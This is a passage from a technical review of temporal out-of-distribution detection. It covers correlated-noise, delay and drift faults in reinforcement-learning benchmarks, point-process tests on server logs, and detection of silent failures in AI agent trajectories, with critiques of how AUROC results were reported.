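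Nasvytis and colleagues also tried two detectors from statistics that look mainly for changes in the average. They did better than PEDM on ARTS, scoring from 0.64 to 0.79, probably because a long run of readings on one side of zero resembles a change in the average. On Reacher they scored close to 0.5, and in most cases they raised an alarm within the first few steps of an episode, before any fault. This may be because a moving arm produces correlated readings even when nothing is wrong.

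### Where PEDM does better

PEDM's results on Reacher look strange at first. It detects one-step noise quite well and two-step noise not at all. A forecaster that uses only the latest observation can respond to a correlation between neighbouring noise values, but in the two-step version neighbouring values are independent, so 0.50 is what one would expect. (This also supports the view that the variance stayed constant, since a tenfold increase would have made the two-step errors much larger.)

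With one-step noise, PEDM's errors should have shrunk, as forecast errors do when a sensor with correlated noise reads a slow-moving state. Its AUROC would then be far below 0.5. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so their table contains no values below 0.5, and their 0.84 could be an AUROC of 0.16.

The detection delays don't fit this explanation as well. PEDM with CUSUM raised an alarm after 18 to 21 steps in these settings, but the published rule adds up only scores above the average, so shrinking errors would never trigger it. Either the program also checked for unusually low scores, or the errors grew for some other reason.

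DEXTER was weak on several Reacher settings. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.63 on two-step noise in ARNO and 0.51 to 0.56 on one-step noise in ARNS, with average delays above 190 steps in the latter case. ARNS was easier on Cartpole, where DEXTER scored 0.73 to 0.88 and PEDM scored 0.56 to 0.66.

The ranking of the detectors on ordinary faults depended on severity. Nasvytis and colleagues took five faults from Haider and colleagues, such as heavier body parts and a constant push, and tested a minor and a severe form of each on Cartpole and Reacher. PEDM did better in nine of the ten severe comparisons, often by a wide margin. On Cartpole, its AUROC was 0.90 or higher for all five severe faults, and it raised alarms within three steps on average. DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71 on the same faults. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both detectors together, which makes sense for catching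 both faults that have a large effect in a single step and faults that show only over several steps.

A high AUROC did not always lead to an alarm. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 or higher on four of the severe Reacher faults, but its average detection delay on three of them was over 190 steps, in episodes of about 200. The CUSUM threshold was apparently too high for those three faults, even though the scores separated normal from faulty steps almost perfectly.

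### A settling phase that looks like a detection

DEXTER won nine of the ten comparisons on minor faults, which is hard to believe. The minor faults changed most parameters by about 1%, and Haider and colleagues found that they hardly affected the agent's reward. Yet DEXTER scored higher on the minor form than on the severe form of nine of the ten faults. Nasvytis and colleagues say this is because DEXTER needs a longer window, but the window was ten steps for both forms.

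A better explanation comes from Haider and colleagues' own tests. On some machines, each episode starts with a short phase of movement from the initial position to a stable one. This phase is a small part of the training data, so detectors that look for rare states give it high scores. It also comes before most faults, so its steps count as normal. The detector then scores many normal steps higher than the faulty ones, and the AUROC drops below 0.5 even if the fault has no visible effect. With minor faults on Cartpole, an isolation forest on single observations had an AUROC of 0.23.

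Taking the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC turns 0.23 into 0.77. DEXTER also uses isolation forests, and its values for the five minor faults on Cartpole were between 0.72 and 0.76. A detector that did not respond to the faults could have produced the same values. The results for the severe faults are also consistent with this explanation. If a fault raises the detector's scores after its onset, the true AUROC rises from around 0.25 towards 0.5, so the reported figure falls from 0.75 towards 0.5 as the detector starts to respond to the fault.

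Nasvytis and colleagues justify the reporting rule as a two-sided test, which flags scores that are either too high or too low. A two-sided test is reasonable because correlated noise can shrink errors, but it has to flag both directions at once, for example by scoring the distance from the average score under normal conditions. The reporting rule instead picks the better direction afterwards, which requires knowing which steps were faulty.

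ARTS has no machine and no settling phase, so this problem can't explain DEXTER's 0.89 and 0.83 there. It probably doesn't explain values like 0.99 on Acrobot either, because those rise with the strength of the noise. The 0.81 and 0.85 for light noise on Cartpole are more doubtful. A run without any fault would show whether the problem affects them, because an AUROC far from 0.5 on such a run could only come from the time of the step. Mittag and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing scores after a fault with clean scores from the same time steps.

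### Two statistics instead of 794

DEEDEE, the detector of Aljaafari and colleagues, keeps DEXTER's ten-step windows and isolation forests but replaces the 794 statistics with the window mean and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\Big),$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings. The similarity is highest when all ten readings are equal.

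Training on 45 episodes of 100 steps took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE on the ARNO and ARNS versions of Cartpole and Reacher. In ARNO, its AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in six of the twelve settings, equal in one and lower in five, and averaged 0.86 to DEXTER's 0.81. In ARNS, its AUROC was higher in ten of twelve settings and averaged 0.79 to DEXTER's 0.70. The biggest gain over DEXTER was on Reacher with medium one-step noise in ARNS, where DEEDEE scored 0.87 and DEXTER scored 0.51.

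Discarding nearly all of the 794 statistics can help because many of them mean little when computed from ten readings. A forest that chooses among all of them at random will seldom split on the few that a fault changes, whereas DEEDEE's forest has only two to choose from.

DEEDEE may have had an advantage. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on 100 separate episodes and don't say whether those contained faults. If the episodes did, DEEDEE had information about the faults that it wouldn't have in a real deployment.

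DEEDEE's results on the ordinary faults are no better than DEXTER's, and they deserve the same suspicion. On Pusher, another robot arm, nine of its ten values lie between 0.83 and 0.85, whether the fault is minor or severe. Haider and colleagues say that Pusher and Cartpole have prominent settling phases. The comparison with DEXTER also seems to contain a copying error. For heavier body parts on Reacher, Aljaafari and colleagues give DEXTER 0.85 and 0.88, the same as its values on Pusher, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. DEEDEE's 0.72 for both forms of the fault is about level with those original figures.

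### Why two statistics are enough

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise without computing any autocorrelation. The variance of the window mean partly explains this. For pure one-step noise at $\phi = 0.95$, this variance alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. Two-step noise amounts to two interleaved series of five readings each, which lowers the variance of the mean from 0.85 to 0.46 and the AUROC to 0.72.

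The similarity measure is more sensitive to the spread within the window. Its nine squared differences add up to 11 on average for two-step noise, compared with 18 for independent noise and 3.9 for one-step noise. Both calculations therefore predict that two-step noise is harder to detect than one-step noise. They also predict that light noise is harder to detect than strong noise, because on a real machine the noise is added to the machine's own motion.

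Aljaafari and colleagues tested each statistic alone, which makes it possible to check these predictions. Their AUROC values in ARNO were:

| Machine and noise | Both, one-step | Mean only | Similarity only | Both, two-step | Mean only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, light | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Cartpole, medium | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
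| Cartpole, strong | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reacher, light | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Reacher, medium | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reacher, strong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The Reacher results match the predictions fairly well. Both statistics do worse on light noise than on medium, and neither does better on two-step noise than on one-step. The similarity measure seems to account for most of the detection performance, since adding the mean didn't change its AUROC in seven of the twelve settings in the table.

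The mean on Cartpole doesn't follow the pattern. Its AUROC of 0.80 is close to the calculated 0.79, but it is the same for light, medium and strong one-step noise, and two-step noise doesn't lower it. If the mean were responding to the noise, its AUROC should fall as the noise gets weaker. The settling phase would produce the same AUROC at every noise strength, so the match with 0.79 may well be a coincidence. DEEDEE has no published result on ARTS, where the calculation would apply exactly and the settling phase would have no effect.

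We can also use the calculations to build a fault that DEEDEE would struggle with. One example is noise of constant variance with a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring values, $-0.225$ between values two steps apart, and zero beyond that. In a ten-step window the positive and negative terms cancel, so the variance of the mean is exactly 0.10, as for independent noise. The squared differences add up to 18.05 on average instead of 18. A likelihood-ratio test designed for this noise would still detect it in about 90 steps, at a threshold of $\ln 1000$. Aljaafari and colleagues call for harder benchmarks that might make small sets of statistics insufficient, and this kind of noise would be simple to add.

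## Delayed readings and slow faults in a simulated lander

A delayed sensor would be harder for DEEDEE to detect than most correlated noise. Its readings are real and in the right order, so nearly every window of ten readings looks like one from a normal run. Mittag and colleagues included sensor delay among the nine faults in *OOD-RL-Bench*.

Mittag and colleagues used LunarLander, a simulated moon lander that has to touch down safely. At every step, the lander reports eight numbers: its horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. An RL agent responds by firing the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. They trained one agent, fitted eight detectors to 30 of its normal runs, and tested them on 20 more runs for each fault. Each run lasts 500 steps, and the fault always starts at step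 166.

Three of the detectors score one state at a time. One measures the distance from the average state, one is an autoencoder, and one is a kernel density estimate, which gives high scores to states with few training states nearby. A fourth, ensemble disagreement, trains several networks to forecast the next state and measures how much their forecasts differ, without comparing them to the state that followed. The other four are PEDM, a set of window features, a CUSUM detector, and a "Lyapunov" detector, which measures how fast a run moves away from similar normal runs.

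### Genuine states at the wrong time

Mittag and colleagues add the delay to the recording of a finished normal flight. At each step, the detector receives a state from up to ten steps earlier, together with the action the agent has just chosen.

They then compare the faulty recording with the original from step 166 onwards. With a delay of ten steps, the faulty recording contains the states from steps 156 to 489, and the original contains those from 166 to 499. The two share 324 of their 334 states. Even if the remaining ten in each were as different as possible, a detector that scores single states would have an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

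For the delay, *OOD-RL-Bench* prints only two AUROC values, 0.697 for PEDM, the best of the eight, and 0.533 for the window features. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, followed up with more detectors and ten agents per machine. Averaged over five levels of severity, their results for the delayed lander include:

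| Detector | What it compares | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | single states | 0.504 |
| Density estimate | single states | 0.509 |
| Autoencoder | single states | 0.507 |
| Ensemble disagreement | state and action | 0.518 |
| CUSUM | states over time | 0.501 |
| Window features | states over time | 0.514 |
| Lyapunov | states over time | 0.498 |
| DEXTER | states over time | 0.508 |
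| DEXTER+C | states over time | 0.570 |
| STI | state and next state | 0.517 |
| Forecast error of one network | state, action and next state | 0.688 |
| ACTI | state, action and next state | about 0.68 |
| PEDM | state, action and next state | 0.733 |

The single-state detectors stay within the calculated limits, but most detectors that read windows of states do no better. The delayed states follow one another just as they did in the original flight, except when the delay begins and the recording jumps back a few steps. That jump may explain DEXTER+C's 0.570, because a running total retains the effect of one large score for a while.

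The delay breaks the match between actions and states. When the agent fires the main engine, the next reading should show the lander descending more slowly, but with a delay of eight steps, the change appears eight readings later. A detector therefore has to compare each action with the readings that follow it.

ACTI and STI show how much the action matters. ACTI, the new detector in the follow-up, has one network that forecasts the next state from the current state and action, and another that works backwards from the next state. It scores how unusual the gap between their log-likelihoods is for that step of a run, and averages this over 20 steps. STI is the same detector without the actions. On the four faults in the paper's main comparison, seeing the actions raised the AUROC by only 0.010. On the delayed lander it made the difference between 0.517 and about 0.68. (The backward network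 added little. A version without it had much the same AUROC and raised alarms slightly sooner.)

Even PEDM has difficulty detecting the delay, because an old state is inconsistent with the current action only if the agent has changed its action in the meantime. If a detector detected a fraction $q$ of the faulty steps with certainty and guessed on the rest, its AUROC would be $(1+q)/2$, so an AUROC of 0.697 corresponds to detecting 39% of the delayed steps.

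PEDM was also no use as an alarm. In the original benchmark, its first alarm came on average 323 steps after the delay began, out of a possible 334. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped, since a threshold that catches 95% of delayed steps also flags 85% of normal ones. The window features raised an alarm after 73 steps, but this isn't evidence of detection, because a detector that flagged 5% of all readings at random would raise its first alarm after about 20.

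A more direct test would check which action best explains the lander's latest movement. An engineer could give a forecasting model the current action, then the previous one, and so on back to ten steps ago, and add up the model's errors over a window for each delay. If an older action consistently gives the smallest total, the readings are late. None of the detectors in the table runs this test.

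The results on a small version of the video game Breakout are harder to explain. DEXTER+C had the best AUROC for the delay, 0.720, while PEDM had only 0.540. STI reached 0.662 without seeing any actions. Delayed windows should be just as genuine in Breakout as in the lander, so the detectors must have picked up something else. The jump at the start of the delay could explain these scores if many games ended soon afterwards, but this is a guess.

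Mittag and colleagues didn't test the delay on their other four machines, a swinging pendulum and three walking or running robots. They tested a fault only if its measured effect on the recording didn't shrink as its severity increased, and the delay failed that check on these machines. This is probably because the machines move in cycles, so a reading that is one full cycle late closely resembles the current one.

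A delay in a real lander might be easier to notice, because the agent would steer by old readings and correct too late, and the craft would probably reach states that are rare in normal flights. A stuck actuator has a similar effect. Mittag and colleagues apply this fault during the flight by making the lander repeat an earlier engine action. The density estimate detects the fault with an AUROC of 0.919, although it scores only states, not actions.

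### Shuffled coordinates

The correlation break shuffles some of the eight coordinates across time. The window features detect it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The fault is not purely temporal, however, because a single shuffled reading may combine a high altitude with both legs touching the ground.

The follow-up confirms that single states contain a clue. On the lander, the distance from the mean scored 0.600, the density estimate 0.647 and the autoencoder 0.664. All are well below the 0.940 of the window features, but also clearly above chance. On a humanoid robot with 45 coordinates, the distance from the mean reached 0.906, presumably because more coordinates have to fit together. (The density estimate, which copes badly with many dimensions, managed only 0.531 there.)

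Shuffling whole states, with all eight coordinates kept together, would make the fault purely temporal, and any single-state detector would score exactly 0.5.

At the other extreme, the regime switch moves every coordinate away from its normal average and widens its spread, so the marginal distribution changes immediately. The density estimate detected it with an AUROC of 0.997 and raised an alarm in the first faulty step of every run.

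### Slow drift and a fault tied to one engine

Other faults change how the lander moves. In gradual drift, the simulator multiplies every change of state by a factor that starts at 1, rises for 200 steps, and then stays constant. The lander's position might then change twice as fast as its reported velocity implies. A one-step forecast can reveal this mismatch even if the states before and after the step both look ordinary.

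PEDM had the best AUROC on this fault, 0.869. The follow-up also included weaker forms of the drift. In that study, PEDM scored 0.729 on the lander, and the three single-state detectors scored between 0.533 and 0.556.

The drift's slow start seems to explain most of the drop in PEDM's score compared with a sudden fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when the factor jumped straight to its full value of 2.2. Mittag and colleagues also tested smaller sudden jumps, and the AUROC fell as low as 0.608. If the drift also ends at 2.2, averaging these results along the ramp predicts an AUROC of about 0.84, close to the measured 0.869.

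Its alarm again came far too late, after 326 steps on average, while the window features took 81 steps and had an AUROC of 0.799. Danesh and Fern's combination of forecast errors and CUSUM might have caught the drift sooner, but *OOD-RL-Bench* doesn't include it.

The fault tied to one action was the hardest of the nine to detect. It enlarges the lander's movements only in steps where the agent fires the main engine. PEDM had the best AUROC on it, 0.636, but raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

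Part of the difficulty comes from the labels, which count every step after onset as faulty, even when the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. By the formula used for the delay, a detector that recognised 27% of these steps with certainty would get an AUROC of 0.636. If the agent fires the main engine that often, PEDM may already be catching nearly every step in which something is wrong. The follow-up excluded this fault on the lander because at least one of five agents used the engine in fewer than 20% or more than 80% of steps. If the engine fired in 20% of steps, a detector that considers one step at a time could not get an AUROC much above 0.60.

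### Scores that rise in every flight

All these AUROC values depend on which normal steps are used for comparison. Each run contains 166 normal steps before the fault. If scores after onset were compared with scores from those steps, a detector that ignored the lander and returned the current step number would have an AUROC of 1, because every step after onset has a higher number than every step before it.

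Some real detectors resemble this clock, because some phases of a landing are harder to model than others. The settling phase in Haider and colleagues' tests has a similar effect in the opposite direction. Mittag and colleagues measured the problem by labelling the later part of fault-free runs as faulty. The Lyapunov detector scored 0.812, and five others, including PEDM and CUSUM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The density estimate scored 0.376, meaning it rated the later part of a normal flight as more normal than the beginning.

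The solution is to repeat each run with the same random seed but without the fault, then compare the two runs' scores from step 166 onwards. The clock gives both runs identical scores, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. The Lyapunov detector's average AUROC over the nine faults falls from 0.901 to 0.539, and PEDM's from 0.935 to 0.874.

Starting the fault at a random moment, as Danesh and Fern did, doesn't fully fix this. Within any one run, the faulty steps still come after the normal ones, so the clock scores 1. If a researcher pools the scores from many runs and the fault is equally likely to start at any moment, the clock scores 0.83.

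The correction also has a weakness, because it pools all the steps after onset before computing the AUROC. Suppose a score rises by 1 at every step and a fault adds 34 to it. Each faulty score is then higher than the normal score from the same step, but the AUROC is only about 0.60 because many normal scores from later steps are even higher. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC of 0.539 therefore doesn't prove that its scores contain almost no information about the faults. Subtracting the average normal score for each step first, as ACTI does, would remove most of this effect.

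The follow-up shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In a trial with one agent and the uncorrected comparison, adding actions appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With ten agents per machine and the corrected comparison, the gain was 0.010. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI, could distinguish late steps from early ones in fault-free runs.

Recorded data can have the same problem. Wu and Keogh noticed that many anomalies in the Yahoo and NASA collections come near the end of a series, probably because many machines run until they fail, at which point the data stops. An algorithm that simply labels the last point as abnormal has a good chance of being right. *PaAno* (2026), a paper on a newer anomaly detector, still lists anomalies that occur only at the end of a series among the flaws of common benchmarks.

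A detector in use has no fault-free copy of the current run, but it can compare each score with the normal scores for that step if every run starts from a similar point. In the follow-up, ACTI raised alarms about 16 steps sooner on average with this method than with a single normal profile for the whole run. The method doesn't suit a machine that runs continuously.

### Why CUSUM did so badly

CUSUM averaged 0.495 over the nine faults, the worst result of the eight detectors, although it is designed to detect lasting changes. Mittag and colleagues had expected it to do well on gradual drift in particular.

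A normal landing is itself a lasting change, because the lander starts high and ends low. The detector measures how far each reading lies from one fixed average. Suppose the lander's height stays one standard deviation below average for the last 200 steps of a normal flight. If CUSUM ignores the first half of a standard deviation at each step, its total still grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 100 without any fault. Suppose instead that a fault adds half a standard deviation to those height readings. They are then only half a standard deviation below average, so the total does not grow and the faulty flight gets a lower score than the normal one.

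The correlation break produced this reversal in the follow-up, where CUSUM scored 0.390 on it, below chance. Normal readings stay on one side of their average for long stretches. Shuffling breaks up these stretches, so the deviations cancel instead of accumulating.

CUSUM did better on the three walking or running robots, which repeat much the same movement throughout a run, than on the lander. On the four faults that the follow-up tested on every machine, it scored between 0.860 and 0.884 on the robots and 0.637 on the lander. This fits the explanation only loosely, because the distance from the mean also did better on the robots.

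*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) addresses a similar problem in an agent's rewards, which also depend on one another and change in distribution during an episode. Greenberg and Mannor treat the rewards of an episode as one list and test whether the averages in that list have fallen. Their test was often orders of magnitude more powerful than standard tests. A CUSUM detector for the lander could likewise subtract the normal average for each step, although setting its alarms would still require accounting for the dependence between readings.

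### One lander and one agent

The rankings in *OOD-RL-Bench* come from one agent on one machine. Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of their software, and their versions of the detectors are reference implementations. Some results reflect choices that another engineer would make differently. For example, PEDM took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. In the follow-up, which allowed alarms on about 5% of normal steps, PEDM needed 12.5 steps, though on different faults and machines.

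The follow-up is a stronger test in most respects, because it covers six machines and its researchers fixed the severity levels before running any detector. But only four faults passed their checks on all six machines: random noise, readings that drop to zero, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. The first three change single readings directly, and the stuck actuator soon takes the machine into unusual states. ACTI's average AUROC of 0.958 on these faults, the highest of the fifteen detectors, is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects temporal OOD.

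## Logs in which every entry is ordinary

Each entry in a server log has a time and a type, such as "user logged in". A fault may change only when the entries arrive, so that each one is genuine but comes at the wrong time, like a delayed reading from the lander. The log of an AI agent can contain a different kind of fault, in which every action is acceptable but the run as a whole makes no progress.

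### A hundred requests in a hundred seconds

A temporal point process is a random process whose outcome is a list of event times. Its conditional intensity $\lambda^*(t)$ is the rate at which new events arrive at time $t$, given all the events so far. In a standard Poisson process, the rate is always 1. In a Hawkes process, each event raises the rate for a while, as when one earthquake sets off others. In a self-correcting process, each event lowers the rate, so the events are more evenly spaced.

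Suppose requests to a server normally arrive as a Poisson process averaging one per second. One day a script replaces the customers and sends a request exactly every second. In both cases, about 100 requests arrive in 100 seconds. No single request reveals the script, and neither does any single gap, because gaps of about one second are also common between random arrivals.

A standard check on arrival times, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, compares the share of events so far with the share of time that has passed, and takes the largest difference. With 100 random arrivals, that difference exceeds about 0.13 only 5% of the time. For the script it is 1/101, or 0.0099. The script therefore passes more comfortably than real customers practically ever would. (A two-sided version of the test, which also treats a suspiciously good fit as strange, would catch it.)

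The sum of the squared gaps is more informative. The 100 requests divide the 100 seconds into 101 gaps, including those before the first request and after the last. When all the gaps are equal, their squares add up to $101 \times (100/101)^2$, or 99.0, the smallest possible total. For $N$ random arrivals in $V$ seconds, the expected total is $2V^2/(N+2)$, which is 196.1 here, with a standard deviation of 19. The script's total is five standard deviations below the expected one.

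This is the idea behind the test that Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes*, propose. Their statistic is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{N+1} w_i^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th gap. It comes to 0.99 for the script and averages close to 2 for random arrivals.

An older version of the statistic, from 1946, also included the number of events as a factor, which made it nearly insensitive to that number. Shchur and colleagues dropped this factor so that $\psi$ would also respond to missing events. If the server goes silent after 50 seconds, the silence alone adds 2,500 to the sum of squares. A KS test on the gap lengths would hardly be affected, because the silence is only one gap among about fifty.

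### From a real log to random arrivals

Normal traffic is rarely a Poisson process, since customers sleep at night and one request often leads to another. To correct for this, we can measure time by the number of events a model predicts, called the compensator, $\Lambda^*(t) = \int_0^t \lambda^*(u)\,du$. If a server normally gets ten requests a minute by day and one a minute by night, rescaled time passes ten times as fast by day. If the model is right, the rescaled times $\Lambda^*(t_i)$ provably form a standard Poisson process, however complicated the original process was.

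The full method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on normal sequences to estimate the conditional intensity from past events.
2. Use the network to rescale the times in a new sequence. If there are several types of event, rescale each type separately and join the results end to end.
3. Compute $\psi$.
4. Compare it with the values for normal sequences, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low or unusually high.

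Step 4 uses real normal sequences rather than samples from the network. No trained network is exactly right, so even normal data won't look perfectly Poisson after rescaling. A comparison with the network's own samples would count the network's errors as anomalies in the data.

The statistic $\psi$ doesn't depend on the order of the rescaled gaps. The order of events can affect $\psi$ only through the network, which uses past events to set the rate. If normal traffic is Poisson, a well-trained network predicts a constant rate. A fault that rearranged the usual gaps so that long and short ones alternated would then leave $\psi$ unchanged.

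### Simulated servers and real logs

Shchur and colleagues first tried $\psi$ on simulated departures from a standard Poisson process. In five of six cases, $\psi$ was the best or close to the best of four statistics. The exception was the self-correcting process, whose events are more evenly spaced than those of a Poisson process.

$\psi$ catches the script easily because the script is an extreme case. When the number of events varies too, the sum of squared gaps over 100 seconds has a mean of 198 and a standard deviation of 28. A milder fault that only halves the variance of the gaps lowers the sum to about 150, which is less than two standard deviations below the mean.

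Another simulation resembles the delayed sensor. "Trigger" events arrive at random, three per unit of time on average, and each leads to a "response" about one unit later. The fault lengthens this delay by up to half a unit. Each stream by itself looks the same as before, and only the relation between the two changes. In a third test, a server sends work to two machines, one of which fails while the other takes on its load, so the total number of events stays roughly the same. The network's log-likelihood, which measures how probable the whole sequence is under the network, failed completely as a detector here, while $\psi$ separated normal and faulty sequences perfectly even when the fault was present for only 5% of the time.

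To get a real log, Shchur and colleagues ran Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made of many small services, and recorded when entries of four types appeared in one service's log. They trained on about 14 hours of normal operation, then corrupted, duplicated or delayed data packets sent between services. A second dataset consists of earthquake times in 72-hour windows. The area around San Mateo, California, provides the normal data, and three other areas provide the OOD data.

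Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences*, repeated these tests and added a method of their own, CADES. The AUROC values, as percentages, were:

| Fault or region | Log-likelihood, 2021 | $\psi$, 2021 | Log-likelihood, 2025 | $\psi$, 2025 | CADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of packets corrupted | 75.9 | 95.5 | 90.92 | 95.03 | 96.48 |
| 10% of packets corrupted | 99.0 | 99.4 | 98.98 | 99.30 | 99.48 |
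| 1% of packets duplicated | 88.1 | 90.9 | 81.97 | 91.46 | 92.88 |
| Delay in one service | 90.9 | 97.6 | 99.55 | 96.10 | 98.15 |
| Delay in all services | 96.1 | 99.6 | 96.30 | 99.16 | 99.33 |
| Anchorage | 88.0 | 88.3 | 88.16 | 91.73 | 99.31 |
| Aleutian Islands | 97.0 | 99.8 | 97.08 | 99.80 | 99.95 |
| Hemet, California | 96.9 | 92.6 | 96.96 | 93.82 | 99.30 |

When another group repeated the test, the results for $\psi$ changed little, but those for competing statistics were less stable. The log-likelihood gained 15 points on lightly corrupted packets, and the KS test on gaps fell from 98.9 to 47.46 on the delay in one service. Retraining the same kind of network in 2021 had barely changed the KS result, so the drop probably comes from a difference in setup, perhaps in how the two networks model the gaps. Whatever the cause, one column of such a table is weak evidence of which statistic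 is best.

These numbers also come from few faults. The log contains 22 abnormal 30-second windows for each fault, and each injection lasted ten minutes, so all 22 seem to come from a single episode. Neither comparison includes a plain count of events, although corrupted packets could easily change how many entries a service writes, and some regions have more earthquakes than others.

### When two faults cancel

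Because $\psi$ depends on both the number of events and their spacing, a change in one can hide a change in the other. Fewer events make the gaps longer and raise $\psi$, while even spacing lowers it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which events arrive exactly two seconds apart instead of at random at an average of one per second. The squares of fifty 2-second gaps add up to 200, so $\psi$ is exactly 2, about the same as for normal traffic. Checking $\psi$ alone would therefore miss the change, but counting the events would show that half are missing.

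CADES uses two scores instead of one. The first measures how far the rescaled arrival times are from an even spread over the window, and the second measures how far the gaps between them are from the exponential distribution that a Poisson process produces. Each score gets a conformal p-value that is small when the score is unusually low or unusually high. CADES then doubles the smaller p-value, which is the Bonferroni correction. Unlike Fisher's method, this correction remains valid however strongly the two p-values depend on each other.

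Zhang and colleagues also compute the p-values from sequences that the network never saw in training. The 2021 method reused its training sequences, which a network tends to fit better than new ones. Its false-alarm rate on the server log was well above the target, while the average rate with CADES stayed at or below it. On the earthquake data, both methods met a 5% false-alarm target, and CADES flagged 95% of the Anchorage windows, against 74% for $\psi$. However, the guarantee requires independent sequences, and 30-second slices of one server log are no more likely to be independent than neighbouring video frames.

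All of this assumes that the training data contains no anomalies. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) applies point processes to social media, where the training data already includes the accounts to be detected. It therefore adjusts the timing score with a second score from a language model.

### Runs of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, often by calling tools such as a web search or a database. Its log, usually called a trajectory, lists those steps. A run can fail without logging an error message, which researchers call a silent failure.

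Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, collected runs from two systems in which several agents work together. One answers questions about the stock market and the other researches and writes documents. They varied the user's request, the instructions to the agents and the language model. This gave 4,725 runs of the stock assistant, 2,921 of them abnormal, and 894 runs of the writing assistant, 573 of them abnormal. (The paper gives the first total as 4,275, but its own breakdown adds up to 4,725.)

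A run counted as abnormal if it left the path an expert had laid down for that request, called the same agent or tool more than once, or had a step that returned an error. A returned error isn't a silent failure in the usual sense.

Each detector received 16 features of the whole run, including the number of steps, the number of distinct steps, the time taken and the number of tokens used (units of text a language model processes). XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and learned from labelled runs, classified 98.0% of the stock runs and 94.8% of the writing runs correctly. Support vector data description, which learns a boundary around normal runs only, classified 96.5% and 89.6% correctly. Labelling every run abnormal would have been correct for about 62% of the stock runs and 64% of the writing runs.

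These figures are high, but the labels make the task easier than it sounds. Any repetition counts as abnormal, and a run has repeated something if it has more steps than distinct steps. Subtracting one count from the other could therefore find most of the 1,484 "cycles" in the stock data, and the most influential features were unordered counts of this kind. The definition is also strict enough that an agent completes a cycle by looking up two share prices with the same tool.

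The misses are more relevant to temporal OOD detection. XGBoost missed 13 of 438 abnormal stock runs in the test set, and the boundary method missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed runs tended to be short and took a wrong path without repeating anything or causing an error. Their counts looked normal, so only the choice of steps could have shown that they were abnormal.

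### Does the order of the steps help?

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compares detectors that ignore the order of steps in a run with one that uses it. The detectors that ignore order average the embeddings of all the steps, and the best of them had an F1 score of 0.69. The detector that uses order, also called Trajectory Guard, is a recurrent network that reads the steps in sequence and also compares them with the task. It scored 0.92.

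The averaging methods did very badly. Flagging every run in the synthetic test set, which has 836 abnormal runs and 1,000 normal ones, would score 0.63, better than two of the three methods. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because Trajectory Guard also has the task description and its own training objective. Run length may also have helped it, because a language model made the abnormal runs by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal ones, which made them longer on average. In one printed example, four steps of a telecom support task became six, including "Search for new applications to download".

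Advani also reports that Trajectory Guard caught 86% and 92% of failures in two outside collections. Those collections contain no normal runs, so neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate, and a detector that always raised an alarm would catch 100% of the failures.

### The strangest step and the whole run

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) comes closest to comparing single steps with whole runs. In its main test, an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and a run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded.

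Their detector records the agent's internal activations just before each step and measures how far they lie from the average over successful runs. The score for the run is the score of its strangest step. They compared it with several methods that score the run as a whole:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Strangest step, from activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Search for repeated steps | 0.670 |
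| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Tool sequences absent from successful runs | 0.619 |
| Similarity to the text of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Language model asked whether the run failed | 0.433 |

Scoring steps seems to work best, but the agent computes each step's activations from the whole conversation so far. A step can therefore look strange because of what came before it, so the detector isn't per-datapoint in the way that a detector scoring single video frames is.

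Transcript length also explains part of the lead. Failed runs tend to be longer, and the maximum over many steps tends to be higher than the maximum over a few, even if no step is unusual. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.679. On runs without any tool error, which best fit the idea of a silent failure, it was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720).

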